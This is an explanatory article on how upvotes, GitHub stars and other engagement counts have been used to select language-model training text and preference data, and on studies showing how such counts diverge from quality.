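# Upvotes, stars and shares as quality filters for language model training data

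## What are engagement signals, and why were they taken for signs of quality?

An engagement signal is a count of how many people upvoted, liked, starred, shared or replied to a piece of content. Websites keep these counts mainly to decide what to show the next visitor. People who build language models, the programs behind chatbots, also use them to choose which text a model learns from and which of two answers it learns to prefer.

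The best-known early example is WebText, the text OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI built it from pages linked on Reddit, a discussion site whose members post links and vote each other's posts up or down. A post's karma, or score, is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues report that they collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma. This gave them 45 million links. The version they trained on left out links from after December 2017, duplicates and all of Wikipedia, and contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

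They described three karma as a rough sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", and called the rule a starting point. In a footnote to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the public announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI made the stronger claim that the rule led to better text than other web collections offered. Neither document reports a test of that claim, such as training a second model on pages with less karma.

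Reddit's members also voted on something different from what the model read. They vote on a post, which consists of a headline, a link and the community (the "subreddit") where someone put it, whereas OpenAI kept the linked page, not the headline. A member can upvote a post without following the link. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged the clicks and votes of 309 Reddit users from August 2015 to July 2016, which falls inside the period that WebText covers. These users voted on 41,540 posts, and for 30,421 of them, or 73%, they voted without first opening the content or the comments. The figure is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole, because the participants were volunteers and the browser extension that recorded them could not detect whether someone had already read the article elsewhere.

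### The problem that votes solved

Language models need more text than any group of people could read. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added every month. At one second per page, one person would need nearly 8,000 years to get through it.

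Much of the archive is useless for teaching a model to write. Trinh and Le found a large number of documents "whose content are mostly unintelligible", and Radford and colleagues, who cite them, had the same problem in their own first experiments. Trinh and Le kept only the pages most similar to their target test, but Radford and colleagues wanted a general model and did not want to guess its tasks in advance. They ruled out sorting a whole crawl by hand as too expensive. Reddit's members, however, had already done some sorting without pay. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation of a later remake of the dataset, calls this "decentralized curation by design".

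Newer figures confirm that most of a crawl never becomes training data, though bad writing is only part of the reason. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large dataset of sorted web pages, started with 248.4 billion Common Crawl documents, and 23.6 billion, less than 10%, remained after the quality filters. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with 184.9 billion documents and had 41.4 billion left after removing exact copies, before judging the quality of any page.

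Li and colleagues also show how much the share of pages judged "bad" depends on the rules used. At a later step, a conventional set of rules would have kept about a third of their documents, while their own looser set kept 87%. One of the conventional rules removes any page with too small a share of alphabetic characters, which excludes mathematics as well as garbled text.

Rules like this take little compute and work at any scale, but they test only the surface of a text. A person who votes can at least tell a good explanation from fluent nonsense, even if they don't always take the trouble to do so. The 3-karma rule therefore seemed to offer a large amount of human judgment for free.

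The step from vote to training decision is short. Albalak and colleagues split every method of choosing data into a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns the number into a decision. For WebText the number is karma, and the decision is to keep the page if

karma ≥ 3

and to drop it otherwise. A page whose post had earned 3 karma and a page whose post had earned 30,000 went in on equal terms, and the score itself was not part of the text that the model read.

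OpenAI never released WebText, but others rebuilt it from Reddit's records, and EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2* page describes the minimum score as "a proxy for quality". According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor GPT-3, OpenAI later used WebText as its example of good text when it trained a filter for Common Crawl. The smallest version of GPT-2 was still downloaded about 10 million times in a single month, according to the *GPT-2* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

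### How a model learns from text and from preferences

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model processes a huge body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), much as a phone keyboard guesses the next word of a message. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whichever token actually comes next. The model therefore learns to imitate whatever the text contains, including mistakes and jokes. Continual pretraining is the same process applied to new text after the model is finished.

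A quality filter is any rule or model that keeps some documents for training and drops the rest. A second-hand bookshop that refuses books with torn covers is using a crude quality filter.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text, but it may not answer questions in a way people like. Developers therefore add preference tuning, which trains the model to give the answers that people rate higher. The training data often consists of preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. People can't rate every answer a model might give, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer.

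Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training and evaluating the "thinking" version of their larger model, which has 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), took about 56 days. Pretraining and the stages that extend it took roughly 47 of those days, and everything afterwards, including preference tuning, took about 9.

To find out whether a particular choice helps, researchers run an ablation, in which they train models that differ only in that choice and compare the results. To test the 3-karma rule, they would train one model on pages that pass it and another on the same amount of text from pages that fail it.

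### Where popularity enters training

WebText is an example of choosing documents by popularity. Reddit users' votes determined only which pages went into the dataset, and the model learned from the text of those pages. The users had voted before training began, for their own reasons.

Public votes can also supply preference pairs. On a question-and-answer forum, several people answer the same question and readers vote on the answers. If one answer has 40 votes and another has 2, a developer can label the first as better and get a preference pair without paying anyone to compare them. Votes used this way do more than filter text, because training on the pairs pushes the model towards whatever sets popular answers apart from unpopular ones, which could be accuracy, a confident tone or a joke.

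A developer can also reward a deployed model for its own users' reactions, such as clicking a thumbs-up, sending a heart or continuing to talk. Training makes the kinds of answers that did well more common, and users then react to the new answers, so a slight bias in what they click on can grow from one round to the next. An archive of forum votes does not create this loop, because it stays the same while a model trains on it.

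### How a useful proxy stops being useful

Karma is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what one really wants. The queue outside a restaurant is a proxy for good food, and often a decent one. But a proxy stops tracking its target when people use it to select things and select hard enough. This is the general form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, cites his 1975 observation about British monetary policy that a reliable statistical pattern is likely to break down when the authorities start using it to steer the economy.

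A little algebra shows why "hard enough" matters. Write a post's popularity as

P = Q + E

where Q is its quality and E is everything else that draws votes, such as a cute photograph or a lucky hour of posting. Choosing posts with a high P means choosing posts with a high Q and also posts with a high E. If Q and E are independent and both follow bell curves of the same width, a post that stands s points above average in popularity stands, on average, only s/2 points above average in quality. That is disappointing, but more popular still means better.

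Now suppose E is heavy-tailed, meaning that it is usually small but occasionally enormous, as when a post goes viral. The very top of the ranking then fills with posts that had an enormous E, and their position there gives almost no information about Q. In practice, popularity and quality may not be independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that they are and constructs a heavy-tailed case in which optimising the proxy too far works against the goal. By this reasoning, WebText's threshold of 3 karma was a fairly mild filter, and training on only the most upvoted posts on Reddit would be a much stricter one.

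*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the proxy and the goal are only loosely related, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In the extremal variant, the relation holds for ordinary cases but breaks down at the extremes. In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal go together without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from preference tuning. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for high reward scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial variant, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) puts it, "adversaries attempt to game the chosen proxy".

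For popularity counts, the most important distinction in practice is between honest votes and faked ones. The first three mechanisms require no dishonesty, since people can sincerely upvote a page for something other than its quality. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an audit of GPT-2 and its training text, found that an automatic detector rated 4.3% of the documents in WebText as toxic, and that at least 63,000 documents had also been linked on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (put behind restricted access). The detector makes mistakes, and because a page may be linked on several subreddits, the match does not establish whose votes got it past the threshold for inclusion. But such a page could get there without fraud, because members of a community that endorses a hateful article will sincerely upvote it.

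Some people fake votes to manipulate the count. They set up false accounts, or buy stars for a code project on GitHub, and the count rises although nobody's opinion has changed. This problem needs a different remedy from sincere votes for bad content. Removing false accounts does nothing about sincere votes for a hateful article, and a more thoughtful community of voters can't prevent a script from adding fake votes.

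Hardly anyone can have sought a higher Reddit score in order to influence GPT-2, an advantage that later developers could not count on. The links in the model's training text stop in December 2017, and OpenAI did not announce the model until February 2019, so the rule that used karma to select training data was not yet public. Plenty of people may still have wanted higher scores for other reasons.

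## What do votes, stars and shares measure besides quality?

Even when nobody cheats, a score depends on how many people saw a post, who they were, when they came across it and how many votes it already had. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tried to separate these influences on Reddit and on Hacker News, a similar site for links about programming and technology. He recorded the position and votes of articles every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, and modelled the number of votes an article could expect in the next ten minutes as

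expected votes = exp(p + q + a × age + b × log S)

Here p is the visibility of the article's position on the page, q is its appeal to the readers of that site or subreddit, age is the number of hours since posting, and S is its current score. The constants a and b set how strongly age and the existing score affect voting. For Reddit, which also has downvotes, Stoddard multiplied the result by the share of upvotes minus the share of downvotes to get the growth in the score.

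The exponential of a sum is a product, so the formula multiplies visibility by appeal and by the other two effects. An article that nobody sees therefore gets no votes, however good it is. If the formula added the effects instead, enough appeal could make up for having no readers.

### Being seen

Stoddard used Hacker News, which shows 30 articles to a page, as a natural test of how exposure affects votes. He compared articles that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. Whether such an article started on the first page or the second depended on which other articles were competing with it. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. A filter requiring 10 votes would have kept the typical first-page article and dropped the typical second-page one, although both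 entered the ranking with 3 upvotes.

Timing matters for a similar reason. In 2014 Reddit ordered the posts within a subreddit by

log(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes) / 750

The logarithm is to base 10, so going from 1 net vote to 10 lifts a post as far as going from 10 to 100. A post needs ten times as many net votes to stay level with one submitted twelve and a half hours later. A post submitted while most of its readers are asleep may sink before they can vote.

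Popular links are often overlooked at first. Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, studied this after his students complained that links that went nowhere when they posted them became hits when someone else did. According to Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, Gilbert found in 2013 that 52% of the links that reached Reddit's front page had already been posted there at least once without success. Olson (2015) notes that Gilbert studied only r/pics, a subreddit for pictures. For Reddit as a whole, Olson reports the finding that gives his article its title, *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*.

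Gilbert's figure covers only links that eventually succeeded, so it doesn't mean that Reddit misses half of all good links. He considered whether later posters had written better headlines, but most reposts kept most of the original title's words. Erik Martin, Reddit's general manager at the time, was not very worried: "The truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem."

Reposting repairs some of the damage, though unevenly. Stoddard looked at 61,110 YouTube videos that people had submitted to r/videos in 2012. Videos with more than a million views on YouTube were submitted 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos. Of these widely viewed videos that became popular on Reddit, only 59% did so on the first attempt. Under a rule like WebText's, which admitted a page after a single successful post, a well-known page gets several tries at the threshold, while an obscure one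 often gets only one.

### Earlier votes

A visible score can also influence the next person who votes. This is hard to measure because each item on an ordinary site has only one history. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website where the same songs could succeed or fail several times.

Their 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds". Each world kept its own download counts, starting from zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who saw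 no counts.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. The same song's popularity also varied widely between worlds, by more than it varied at random between groups of independent listeners. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them randomly in a grid. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result.

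The counts may have changed only which songs people tried, not which ones they liked. Stoddard cites a later analysis of the same data by Krumme and colleagues, who found that the counts affected which songs people chose to hear but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) found in *Social Influence Bias* that an early upvote raised a comment's final score. In a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than one with no added vote, and upvoted comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. Downvoted comments attracted some further downvotes, but MIT News reports that they also attracted extra upvotes from other readers, a "correction effect" that roughly cancelled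 out the further downvotes.

Taylor (2013), one of the three researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* why they thought an added vote did more than bring out people who were going to vote up anyway. They could follow the same users over time and check who responded to the added votes. More people voted, but there was little sign that those already inclined to vote up turned out in particular. The share of upvotes changed within groups of users, which suggests that at least some of them had changed their opinion of the comment.

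In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) then tested random votes on 93,019 Reddit posts and about 96,000 comments. An extra upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and made the post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. An extra downvote lowered the final score by 5%. For comments, they found almost the reverse of Muchnik and colleagues' pattern. An upvote did not clearly raise the average score, while a downvote cut it by 37%.

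This may be because the two sites ordered comments differently. The site in the earlier experiment ordered them by time alone, so an added vote could only have an effect if people noticed the score. Reddit sorts comments by votes and at the time showed only the top 200 by default. In a long thread, one early downvote could push a comment out of sight before anyone could correct it. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* also attributes the gain for upvoted posts largely to visibility, since a higher score moves a post up the page. For comments this explanation is a guess, because Glenski and Weninger did not record each comment's position in its thread.

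At least half of the posts in their sample ended with a score of 2 or less. If later posts were similar, WebText's threshold of 3 karma was low enough for one or two votes to decide whether a page was included. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an earlier study of random votes on Reddit, estimates that only 0.25% of the site's daily visitors vote on what they view. Raising the threshold would reduce the influence of any single voter, but not the effect of votes attracting more votes, since the added votes made the most difference among posts with high scores.

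### Stars, and a limit to herding

If one vote on a news site can lead to many more, stars might also attract more stars on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A user can star a repository, the collection of files that makes up a project, with a single click. In *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) surveyed 791 developers, and three out of four said they consider the number of stars before using or contributing to a project.

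Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, explain that some people star a repository to find it again later. Others want to recommend it to their followers, whose news feeds show the star, or to encourage its maintainer. Someone who stars a repository as a bookmark may well not have run any of the code yet, so 500 stars do not mean that 500 people have tried the project and found that it works.

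Shen and Sood tested whether stars attract users. In April 2023 they collected 622 repositories for newly published Python packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, and chose 100 at random. They asked acquaintances to star all 100 and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. Afterward, the 75 packages without bought stars had a median of 19 more stars than the packages left alone, and the 25 with bought stars had a median of 69 more.

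Shen and Sood found no detectable difference in median downloads one month after the stars were added, or at four further checks over the next four months. The added stars did not attract more stars, and other developers did not copy the projects or propose changes to them more often. In a companion experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and the inflated counts brought in no extra users either.

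This is hard to reconcile with the 25% gain that Muchnik and colleagues got from a single vote. Shen and Sood suggest that the results differ because the consequences of a mistake differ. A reader risks nothing by upvoting, whereas a developer who builds on a bad package may end up with broken software or a security hole, and so has a reason to inspect it first. They also note that there was no herding on stories about IT in the earlier experiment. That is only weak support for their explanation, because there was also no herding on economics, general news or "fun", and readers of the "fun" section had little at stake.

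The result could also reflect the small size of the campaign, which Shen and Sood limited for ethical reasons. They accept that a longer or larger one might have worked. Stars can also only persuade people who open a project's page, and a new package may have few visitors. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that any public count will grow by itself after a small boost. It provides little evidence about how a developer would choose between a project with 50 stars and one with 50,000.

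### What people react to and what they want

Upvotes and stars take a deliberate click, usually an approving one, but other engagement signals don't imply approval. In 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm ordered each user's feed by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, checked whether people said they wanted the tweets it selected.

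They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then went through both sets in random order and judged the emotions in each tweet, whether it was political, whether it attacked the other political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

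The tweets that the algorithm selected by predicting users' reactions expressed more anger than those in a chronological list of the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). Among political tweets the gap was 0.75. The selected political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers with a worse opinion of the other side. Users still rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list, by 0.18.

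Asking people directly has its own bias. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by the users' answers, anger and hostility fell. But the political tweets that disappeared came mostly from the reader's opponents, and the remaining hostility was aimed at those opponents as often as before.

Feed algorithms mix many signals, so an audit of one does not test like counts on their own. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined some of these signals separately. It compared the personal values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds, such as tradition or caring for others. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their own values moderately well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the reaction and the user's party, where 1 is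 a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to a post because they object to it, so selecting text by number of replies would probably bring in more quarrels. The breakdown rests on only 961 reactions from 149 people, but it gives a reason not to treat replies and likes as interchangeable.

Public counts also depend on who reacts. Epstein and colleagues found that a post's total likes and reposts matched a user's values less well than that user's own likes and reposts did, and that the totals suited Republicans better than Democrats. A public count reflects the taste of a site's most active users, so data filtered by that count will reflect their taste too.

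### How downvotes change what people write

Authors see their scores too, so voting affects the text that a site produces later. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes from four news sites: CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment. Because they could not assign votes at random, they looked for pairs of authors with similar histories who had written equally good comments, one of which readers had voted up and the other down. They judged how good a comment was with a statistical model that predicted its share of upvotes from the wording alone.

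The downvoted authors' next three comments were worse by the same measure, while upvotes brought no consistent improvement. Downvoted authors also posted 30% more often than before, while upvoted authors posted 20% more often and those who got no votes posted about 15% less often. In the following week, downvoted authors were also more likely to downvote others. So a downvote may correctly mark a bad comment and still lead to more bad comments. However, the drop in quality was small, and the model that detected it captured only part of what makes a comment good.

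Cheng and colleagues also found that votes depended on the author as well as the text. After a badly received comment on CNN, the share of upvotes on the author's later comments in the same thread averaged 48 percentage points less than a model predicted from their wording. Real faults that the model missed may explain some of that gap. But two similar comments can evidently get very different scores because of what their authors wrote earlier.

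### When votes do follow quality

Stoddard found a fairly strong link between score and merit, though he had expected these distortions to leave only a weak one. He used his model to estimate the score each article would have received if the same number of people had seen every article and nobody had known the current scores. The correlation between the articles' ranking by this estimate and their ranking by actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News and 0.75 on r/todayilearned, a subreddit for curious facts. It was lowest on r/worldnews, at 0.54. Few mediocre articles became top hits, and few of the best ended up near the bottom.

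The method had passed a reasonable test. Given only the download records from the eight worlds of the music experiment, it very accurately predicted the songs' relative popularity among people who saw no counts. But the comparison excludes articles that hardly anyone saw. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during those two weeks, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. A higher score usually means that the site's readers like an article more when the articles being compared have all been seen, but a low score may only mean that readers never saw the article.

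Stoddard defined quality as the votes an article would get under fair conditions, so a false story that voters like counts as a good one. Outside judges agree with voters much less. Cheng and colleagues had ten paid raters label each of 171 news comments as good or bad without seeing its votes or author. A comment's share of upvotes accounted for only 12% of the variation in these ratings. The raters read each comment without the discussion around it, which must have lowered the agreement, though probably not enough to explain a figure that small.

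Neither study compared votes with factual accuracy or expert judgment. Such a match seems most likely on sites where voters can check answers themselves. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, a reader with a programming problem can run the suggested code before voting. That should tie votes to correctness more closely than on r/worldnews, where few readers can verify a report from abroad. This is an argument about incentives, not a measured result, and it is weaker for questions whose answers are hard to test, such as whether a piece of code is secure. The ability to check answers also doesn't help when an answer arrives after most readers have left.

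### An invented example

Suppose someone asks on a forum why their bread doesn't rise. Five minutes later, someone posts comment A, with the mediocre advice to add more yeast. It stays at the top of the thread all day, and 1,200 people read it. Of these, 5% vote it up and 2% vote it down, for a net score of 36. If its early lead raises that score by 25%, the gain Muchnik and colleagues measured, it ends with 45.

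Comment B arrives the next morning. It explains that hot water kills yeast, gives a safe temperature and describes how to test whether the yeast is still alive. Only 100 people are still reading, and 12% of them vote it up while 2% vote it down, so it ends with a score of 10.

A developer who made a preference pair from the two scores would label A as the better answer, unless they corrected for the ages of the comments. Dividing each score by the number of readers would put B well ahead, with 10 net votes per hundred readers compared with fewer than 4 for A. Public vote counts seldom come with the number of readers, so Stoddard had to estimate it.

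## How do votes decide which text a model is pretrained on?

Developers use votes to choose pretraining text in two ways. They can set a minimum score and drop whatever falls below it, as OpenAI did for WebText. Or they can train a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by how much they resemble popular ones. Unlike a minimum score, a classifier also works on pages nobody has voted on, so votes on a few million pages can affect which of billions are selected.

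### A minimum score

EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication* describes how the developers rebuilt WebText as OpenWebText2. They downloaded archives of Reddit posts, listed every distinct link and copied the text of the linked pages. They then added up the scores of all the posts that shared each link, kept the page if its total was at least 3, and removed near-duplicates.

If three people post the same article and each post ends with a score of 1, the total is 3, so OpenWebText2 includes the article even though no single post reached the 3 karma that WebText required. If two people post another article and their posts end with scores of 5 and −4, WebText's rule would include it, but its total of 1 is too low for OpenWebText2. Adding up the scores makes a page's inclusion depend less on the luck of one post, but it also adds to the advantage that well-known pages already have from being posted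 more often.

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, applied a minimum score to Reddit posts and comments. Unlike WebText, the Reddit portion of Dolma consists of the text that people voted on. The full dataset has three trillion tokens, and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built it for open research on language models. The Reddit portion started from 378 million posts and comments, written between December 2005 and March 2023, and ended up with about 80 billion tokens.

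Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments with a score below 3. They also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, posts shorter than 400 and anything longer than 40,000. They left out text that its authors had deleted or marked as adult, text that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. Text had to pass every rule, so a one-line joke with 5,000 upvotes would be dropped for its length.

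Soldaini and colleagues give two reasons for the vote rule, besides the precedent of WebText. Low scores are more common among comments deep inside a thread, and among comments likely to set off emotionally charged arguments. Neither reason implies that a comment with 3 votes is more accurate than one with 2. Because scores depend partly on a comment's position in the thread, the rule will also remove some careful replies that came late. The researchers support the rule with earlier research, not an experiment of their own. They tested how to lay out the Reddit text, and found that small models did better when each comment was a separate document than when a whole thread formed one document.

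Stars can also serve as a threshold. For Dolma's code, Soldaini and colleagues removed GitHub repositories with few or no stars, a rule they took from StarCoder, an earlier project on models that write code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using stars to choose between copies of a file. Reflection, the company that developed the Beam language model, often found identical files in several repositories and preferred the copy from the repository with more stars and forks (copies that other users make to work on the code). Because the files are identical, this choice makes little difference to the text the model learns from.

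### Carrying votes to pages nobody voted on

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, far more than Reddit's links could supply. WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText, contained 19 billion. Most of the rest had to come from Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that raw or lightly filtered crawl text tended to be worse than text from curated collections, so OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out better pages.

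The classifier's positive examples were WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web, and its negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. Nobody had judged those pages one by one, so some of them must have contained good writing.

The classifier worked on word counts. Software split each page into words and counted how often each one occurred. To keep the table of counts manageable, it used a hash function, a fixed formula that assigns every word to one of a limited number of slots. Word order had no effect, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would get the same score. The classifier then combined the counts by logistic regression:

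score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the counts, w₁, w₂ and so on are weights, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights so that words typical of the positive examples push the score towards 1 and words typical of the crawl push it towards 0. The score estimates how likely a page is to have come from the chosen collections. A well-written page can score low if those collections seldom cover its subject, and a false story can score high if it is written in newspaper style.

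The obvious next step would be to keep every page above some fixed score. OpenAI instead drew a random number for each page and kept the page if

random number > 1 − score

The random numbers came from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces values near zero and occasionally a large one. Raising its shape parameter, α, makes large values rarer. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike its positive examples. It set α to 9 to match the scores its classifier gave to WebText.

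NumPy, the software library that OpenAI used to draw the numbers, gives the density of this distribution as α / (x + 1)^(α + 1) for x ≥ 0. Integrating it from 1 − score upwards gives the probability that a page survives:

chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−α

EleutherAI used the same rule with α = 3 for the Common Crawl portion of *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset for training language models. The difference between the two settings is large:

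| Score of the page | Chance of keeping it, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of keeping it, α = 3 (*The Pile*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

With α = 9, GPT-3's rule is more likely to discard than keep even a page that scores 0.9. Some low-scoring pages still get through because there are so many of them. In a hypothetical crawl of a million pages, 50,000 might score 0.9, 150,000 might score 0.5 and 800,000 might score 0.1. The rule would keep about 21,200 of the pages that score 0.9, 3,900 of those that score 0.5 and 2,500 of those that score 0.1. The lowest-scoring pages would fall from 80% of the crawl to 9% of the pages kept.

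OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and kept 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) puts the discarded share at about 98.7%.

This filtered crawl text made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. WebText2 contained less than 4% of the available tokens but made up another 22% of the mix, because OpenAI trained the model on it almost three times over and used less than half of the filtered crawl. Reddit votes therefore influenced the selection of about 82% of the mix, 22% directly and 60% through a classifier that had also learned from Wikipedia and books. OpenAI reported that the filter improved the model's predictions on several kinds of text from outside the training data but, as Gao notes, gave no detailed analysis.

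*The Pile* relied more heavily on votes for its classifier's positive examples. EleutherAI took them only from OpenWebText2, so every page the classifier learned to treat as good had been linked from a Reddit post with enough upvotes. EleutherAI chose α = 3 to get the amount of text it needed, which kept about 24% of the crawl pages.

### Which pages get high scores

Gao tested whether this kind of filter selects good writing in general or only writing that resembles the pages Reddit users link to. He filtered Common Crawl at several levels of strictness with a classifier trained on OpenWebText2. He then trained a second classifier to distinguish books from a similar collection of Reddit-linked pages, and used it to measure how much of the remaining text resembled books.

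He reasoned that bad web pages look nothing like books, so a filter that selected for quality should raise the share of book-like text as it became stricter. That share stayed about the same until the filter was discarding roughly 60% of pages, then fell sharply. Text resembling the abstracts of medical papers began to disappear even earlier. Part of the fall in book-like text may come from the measure itself, because the second classifier was trained to separate books from Reddit-linked pages and would rate text as less book-like the more it resembled those pages. But models trained on the most strictly filtered text also did worse on most of the tasks that showed a clear trend, as one would expect if the filter were discarding useful text.

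In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) asked whose writing such a filter would keep. OpenAI had not released its filter, so the researchers built a replica. Its positive examples were 80 million words each from OpenWebText (another remake of WebText), Wikipedia and a collection of books, and its negative examples were 240 million words from Common Crawl. The replica told the two kinds apart with about 92% accuracy on text it had not been trained on.

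They then ran it on 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. These newspapers offer one kind of writing from many places, and public records show how wealthy, educated and urban each place is.

An article's subject strongly affected its score. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after adjusting for length and style, and those about sports scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

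A school's location also affected its score, though each factor had a small effect. Gururangan and colleagues compared the average scores of 968 schools, holding other factors constant. A school scored one point higher, on average, if the urban share of its county's population was 14 points higher, if the share of local adults with a college degree was 17 points higher, if local homes cost twice as much, or if the school had four times as many students.

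Together, these differences could give one school's articles an average score about 11 points higher than a similar school's, according to the regression. In this example, the higher-scoring school is in a wholly urban county where 60% of the adults nearby have degrees and a typical home costs $500,000, and the other is in a wholly rural county where the figures are 20% and $125,000. A gap of that size could nearly double a page's chance of being kept under GPT-3's sampling rule, which keeps 1.5% of pages that score 0.41 and 0.8% of pages that score 0.30. This is only an illustration, because articles from one school vary a great deal and the replica's scores may not match those of OpenAI's own filter. The regression explained 14% of the variation between schools.

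The filter's scores hardly followed other standards of quality, which makes these preferences harder to defend. Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between the two groups. For 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' grade was only 0.12. The essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the grade did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels.

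The schools in the study all used the same website template, so they were not a representative sample. The data on wealth and education describe neighborhoods, not the students who wrote the articles. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model, so they could not measure how the filter's selections affect a model's behavior. Two thirds of the replica's positive examples came from Wikipedia and books, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from Reddit votes.

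In OpenWebText, 1% of the 311,000 websites supplied 75% of the documents. The most common sites included the BBC, the New York Times, ESPN and large blogging platforms. A classifier trained on these pages will largely learn the style of professional news and sports writing.

Soldaini and colleagues cite this study when they object to the term "quality filter", arguing that such filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria. They filtered Dolma's web pages with fixed rules and no quality classifier. The Allen Institute went back to classifiers for its later models, so Reddit votes again influenced which text was selected.

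### How old votes reach new models

The classifier they went back to comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing training datasets. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier's positive examples. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. The others were questions and their highest-karma answers from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were random web pages.

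These votes were for the text itself, unlike the votes behind WebText. But they all came from one subreddit, which ties the filter to one format. A plain-language explanation tends to resemble the positive examples more than a novel or a legal judgment does.

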